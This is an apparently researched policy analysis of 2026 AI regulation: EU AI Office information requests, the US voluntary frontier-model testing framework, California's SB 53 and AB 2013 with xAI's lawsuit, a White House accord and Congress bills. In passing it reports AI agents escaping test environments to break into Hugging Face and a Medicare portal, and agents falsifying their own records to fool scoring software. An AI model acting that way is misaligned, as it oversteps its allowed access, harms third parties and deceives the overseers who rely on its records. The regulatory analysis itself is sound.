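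The Commission also needs people and equipment to use its powers. Its AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that judged the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the office. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so it doesn't have to rely only on what developers tell it.

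*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders that Pour Demain and two other groups published in November. The groups warned that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to develop the ability to verify claims about compute and test results. This is the right priority, because a legal right to see a document is worth much less if nobody can tell whether the document is true.

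### The August information requests

The Commission used its new powers for the first time in late August 2026, when it sent formal requests to AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. It did not name the companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* draws on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, and describes two sets of questions.

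The Commission sent the safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said the Commission mainly wanted to know how they prevented people, or AI systems, from stealing the models. It also asked how much access they gave to outside evaluators, what they did with external safety recommendations, and how they monitored their models after release. Some leading developers did not receive these questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

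The Commission sent its copyright questions to companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered its informal enquiries. It asked them to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules.

News reports and lawyers' articles disagree about when the AI Office sent the requests. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August, while a law firm's article on Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date must be wrong, because Euractiv reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week, and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, covered them the same day. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in their dealings with the EU, so he is likely to have seen the letters.

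The sources all give a figure of more than 30 companies, but they disagree on whether it covers all the requests or only the copyright questions. Euractiv and Mondaq apply it only to the copyright questions. Borak applies it to all the requests, and so does *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, a news report that cites a Commission spokesman. Cash.ch also reports that the Commission confirmed sending requests to more than 30 companies about both copyright and safety. The figure is therefore best read as the total. Mätzler says that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, which helps explain the disagreement. If most companies received the copyright questions and only some received the safety ones, the number that received copyright questions would be close to the total.

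The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but developers must answer such requests when they concern AI models. The provision that covers them, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 91*, obliges the developer to supply the information, and Euractiv also reports that companies are legally required to reply. Mondaq explains that a different rule applies to certain AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots, for which the AI Office can send "simple" requests that companies are free to ignore.

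Euractiv adds that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine. A company that ignored the August letter would probably have received a second request before any fine.

### The outcome so far

Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies on 11 October. The Commission has not published the replies or said which companies did not reply. The public therefore can't tell whether the copyright questions led to anything beyond the new summaries on the AI Accountability Lab's list.

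In October the Commission took its safety enquiry further by sending OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their agents' intrusions. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents may be the most revealing, because OpenAI took until mid-August to find the Medicare intrusion in its own records.

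OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied to the Commission by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against them in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined anyone.

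Any case would have to settle whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. Some lawyers think it applies only to models on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official told the site that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. KultureGeek points to Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that arise during development.

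OpenAI could argue that most of the agents involved at Hugging Face ran on a research prototype it never meant to release. The Commission would have a stronger case over the few that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. If a court accepted OpenAI's argument, the EU would have little power over a dangerous model until its developer decided to sell it.

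## US rules: voluntary testing of closed models and state disclosure laws

The European Commission can demand documents from developers of both closed and open-weight models. In the United States, the federal government asks companies to volunteer their models for testing and has reportedly left out open-weight models. Some states have passed binding laws, but California's laws mostly require developers to describe their own practices.

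### The June executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* sees it as a response to models like Anthropic's Mythos, which had found thousands of unknown security flaws in operating systems and browsers. The order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up a testing programme:

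1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The order mentions protecting critical infrastructure in particular.

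The order counts the 30 days of access back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release as news reports often say, so the government could have the model for more than 30 days before the public gets it. Even 30 days is long by current standards, since Anthropic gave outside testers less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Developers do not have to take part. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models. According to Tom's Hardware, an early draft would have made the tests compulsory, and a later draft allowed 90 days for them.

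The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that was ordinary at hacking but unusually helpful to someone building a biological weapon might not qualify. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The NSA has the expertise to judge hacking skills but much less experience explaining its decisions to the public.

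### What is known about the August framework

Officials completed the detailed framework at the beginning of August and presented it to companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, on 4 August. The White House has not published it, so public knowledge of its contents comes from press reports, which rely mostly on unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the framework, which defines a covered model as a closed model that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single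 office in charge.

The access log requirement is useful because it would give investigators a record of who used a model inside the company, one of the hardest things for outsiders to discover. But officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release, not early versions. This makes the government more likely to test the model customers will use. It also means the programme would probably have missed the research prototype that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

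### The exemption for open-weight models

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, added that officials had told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open models would not be tested. Axios reported that the framework also cannot be read as restricting open models after their release. These accounts agree, but they may rely on some of the same unnamed sources.

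The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials at the 4 August meeting said they were considering whether to include open-weight models. On 12 August WIRED reported that the White House planned to include them once they matched the best closed models, such as Mythos and GPT-5.6. The Russian technology site iXBT, summarising WIRED's report, said the change was expected within months but that the government had published no threshold, list of models or revised text.

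There was no public sign by early December that the government had made this change. Because the framework is secret, officials could have changed it without telling anyone outside the programme.

It is also unclear when a model counts as open. Every model is closed until its developer publishes the weights, and Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service before publishing its weights. If the exemption depends on a developer's stated plans, a company could avoid the review by announcing an open release. This matters less while the programme is voluntary, because companies can already decline to take part.

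### Testing before or after publication

The best argument for the exemption is that outsiders can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, and the tools for such tests are improving. On 1 December Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a public set of tools developed with Microsoft and other partners for finding and reducing risks in AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis has used the project's list of risks in a new safety index covering both open-weight and closed models. Nvidia has a commercial interest in making open models look manageable, but others can run the tools and check the results.

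A government that has tested the best closed models also has a rough idea of what open models will be able to do some months later. But it doesn't know which open model will reach that level first or how easily people could misuse it.

The main objection is that only a test before release can change the developer's decision to publish, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the reasons for reviewing closed models apply equally to open ones. His best example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through an outside tester's configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. It would be strange if publishing the weights exempted the newer model from a review that the older one would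 face.

MacCarthy also answers two common objections:

- **Users can remove the safeguards.** Some people conclude that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless. MacCarthy replies that people can remove closed models' safeguards too, for instance by fine-tuning them. This understates the difference, because a closed developer controls who can fine-tune its model and can withdraw the option. A better reply is that testers should remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them.
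- **A ban would not stop criminals.** MacCarthy replies that most people get open models from sites like Hugging Face or run them on large American cloud services, which a US ban could reach. That would keep a dangerous model away from most ordinary users and businesses. It would do little against someone who had already downloaded a copy or could get one from abroad.

The second objection applies mainly to banning a model that is already public. It is much weaker against testing an American model before release, when only the developer has copies.

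Voluntary testing is harder to apply to Chinese models. Moonshot, for example, is unlikely to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency. MacCarthy would make compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling any model in the United States, and thinks this would strengthen the US position in talks with China. This would require compulsory rules, which the administration opposes. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours" after it was completed.

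The administration could include American open-weight models in the voluntary testing without settling any of this. Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI all publish weights and already deal with the White House on AI safety. Exempting their open models means the government has no planned review of these releases, which cannot be reversed once the weights are public.

### Secrecy on the government's side

Classifying the benchmark makes sense because developers who knew the questions could train their models to do well on them, or to do badly and escape the review. Publishing detailed hacking tasks might also help attackers.

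These reasons do not justify keeping the whole framework secret. Disclosing who must protect the model, how long the review lasts and who chooses the trusted partners would not help a developer cheat. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) said the policy would leave other companies, researchers and American allies guessing. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described the framework as known only to a select group of companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

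The public therefore has no regular way to find out which models the government has tested, what it found, or whether a company released a model despite a warning. It also can't tell whether officials treat companies equally. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing early users to punish companies it disagreed with. The concern is realistic, since the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk shortly before the company released Mythos Preview, and Anthropic was suing to overturn the label.

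The government has also stopped publishing CAISI's research. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre, now called CAISSI, lacked a permanent leader and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the public reports had stopped.

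Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others thought closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be true, but outsiders cannot judge whether the findings are sound without published reports.

Independent researchers can partly replace CAISI's reports on open-weight models with their own tests because they can download the same files. They cannot do this for the tests of closed models with the safeguards switched off. A company can advertise that it passed a secret test, but the public would have to trust both the company and the government.

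### What developers must disclose under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required some disclosure since it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer counts as large if it also had annual revenue above $500 million. The table combines the California Legislature's summary of the duties with details of incident reporting from a legal alert by McGuireWoods (2025).

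| Document | Who has to produce it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A framework explaining how the company manages catastrophic risks | Large developers | The public |
| A transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | The public |
| Summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of models | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
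| Reports of critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The same office, which will publish anonymised summaries from 2027 |

The most unusual of these duties is submitting summaries about internal use. The summaries cover models that the public may never see, and the law makes developers assess these models at a stage when OpenAI's prototype was already dangerous. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, developers must submit the summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose. The state receives only the summaries, not the records behind them.

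According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, a developer has to explain "whether and how" it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill does not set a safety standard or require an outside audit, so a company could comply by publishing an honest account of weak precautions.

A dishonest account is riskier, because the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including false or misleading statements. That is much smaller than the EU's maximum fine, but the penalty for false statements gives the public slightly more reason to believe what a developer publishes than the transparency index does.

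Publishing a model's weights does not remove any of these duties. The law defines deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which fits an open-weight release. The compute threshold matters more in practice. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of the computing power needed for the law to apply. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about two-thirds of the threshold. A very capable model can therefore fall outside the law, particularly if its developer trains efficiently.

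### Whether SB 53 would have covered OpenAI's incidents

A developer has 15 days from the discovery of a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out what counts:

- theft or alteration of a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
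- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal probably don't meet the first three conditions, since nobody is known to have been hurt and neither caused close to $1 billion in damage. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the law's catastrophic risks, so the agents' behaviour was of a type the law covers, but on too small a scale.

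It is less clear whether the fourth condition was met. Some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their own records, though METR and Redwood thought the agents were trying to fool the scoring software, not people. OpenAI could argue either way about whether this made a catastrophe more likely. If a law leaves questions like this to the developer, regulators will miss some of the warnings they most need.

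The 15-day deadline would not have brought the Medicare case to light sooner either, because OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the intrusion and the 15 days would have started only then. The report would also have gone to an office in California, which would not necessarily have told Australia.

Members of the public can also report incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. This could be as useful as the formal reports, since OpenAI employees were willing to talk to Reuters about the German wiki.

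The public cannot yet tell whether any company has filed a report, because the reports are confidential and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Only a few companies are large enough for the law to cover, so the state may have to leave much out of the summary to keep them anonymous, which would limit its usefulness.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its duties also depend on the size of the model and the company, so publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer. Illinois has its own frontier safety law, SB 315.

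Similar laws in several states can fill gaps in each other's coverage. For example, a 72-hour deadline in New York would in effect bind a company that also operates in California. But each state would still rely on the developer's own account of what happened.

### California's training-data law

California regulates training data through a separate law, AB 2013, which also took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that Californians can use, whatever the size of the developer. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists some of what a developer has to publish:

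- the sources of its data;
- when it collected the data, and whether it is still collecting more;
- whether the data includes copyrighted material;
- whether the data includes personal information.

A developer can satisfy the law with a high-level summary, without publishing the data. Open-weight developers have the same duty as closed ones because their models are also available to Californians. As with the EU's summaries, outsiders can check the summary only if the developer also publishes the data.

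### xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The lawsuit makes claims under three amendments to the US Constitution, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

**Trade secrets.** The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. When xAI requested an injunction, it called AB 2013 a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime that hands competitors a roadmap" to its methods, as quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

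xAI argues that California cannot force it to publish summaries of its data, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Courts generally give states more freedom to require plain facts about a product than to require opinions, so xAI's claim depends partly on whether courts treat the summaries as fact or opinion.

The Fourteenth Amendment requires laws to be clear enough for people to know how to obey them. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports that xAI considers AB 2013 too vague to meet this standard.

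The trade-secret and vagueness arguments are in tension. With more precise rules from California, companies would know what to publish but might also have to reveal more. As long as the rules stay general, a company can write a summary that gives competitors little help, which weakens the claim that the law destroys its secrets. A summary that vague would also be of little use to an author who wants to know whether xAI trained on her books.

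In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his objection to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, which made it hard for him to find that the company was likely to win. To make a stronger case, xAI would probably have to show the court, perhaps in documents that only the court could read, which particular secrets a summary would expose.

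Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge decided only that xAI had not met the high standard for emergency relief, not whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In late July, when the case was still open, the Knight Institute filed a brief supporting the law. The brief, described in the institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about AI systems. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) also supports California, on behalf of a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups.

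If xAI won its free-speech claim, developers might use similar arguments to challenge the public reports that SB 53 requires. Confidential reports to a regulator would be easier to defend against the trade-secret claim because competitors would not see them. But neither would authors and website owners, who are among those with the most reason to want information about training data.

### The White House accord

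On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, outside audits and board reviews.

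The controls are meant to work during training as well as after release, and to stop models from gaining unintended access to other computers. The accord therefore addresses what went wrong at OpenAI more directly than the August framework does. It also commits whole companies rather than covering particular models, so it includes developers that publish weights, such as Meta and Nvidia.

Officials and the companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

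| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring their models |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim for an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September, because reporters can ask each company in January whether it has hired an auditor. None of the deadlines in CNA's report requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The companies choose and pay their auditors, and the administration had not said by November how it would monitor the commitments. The accord does not clearly give these auditors a stronger position than METR had at OpenAI.

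### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace the voluntary arrangements with binding ones. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House on 23 July with Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the size of the developer, including publishing information about models, managing severe risks, reporting incidents and submitting to independent audits. The audits would go beyond SB 53, under which California has to rely on what developers write about themselves.

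The bill came from a larger package that would also bar states from regulating how companies build AI models, for three years unless Congress renewed the ban. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that, according to Trahan's office, the ban would cover AB 2013, California's training-data law. The office also said that federal rules would govern what the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois cover. If the package passed, a company like xAI could avoid AB 2013 without winning its lawsuit.

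Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal law. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to help build its next models.

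This version would be better for regulators because it would let states keep stricter rules and would cover work inside the developer. But it was not law at the beginning of December. Bills expire when a Congress ends in early January, so Trahan will almost certainly have to reintroduce hers in the new one. Trump could also veto it.

Congress is also considering a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, The Star reported in September in *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). To be credible, warnings about those risks would need published test results, which CAISI used to provide.
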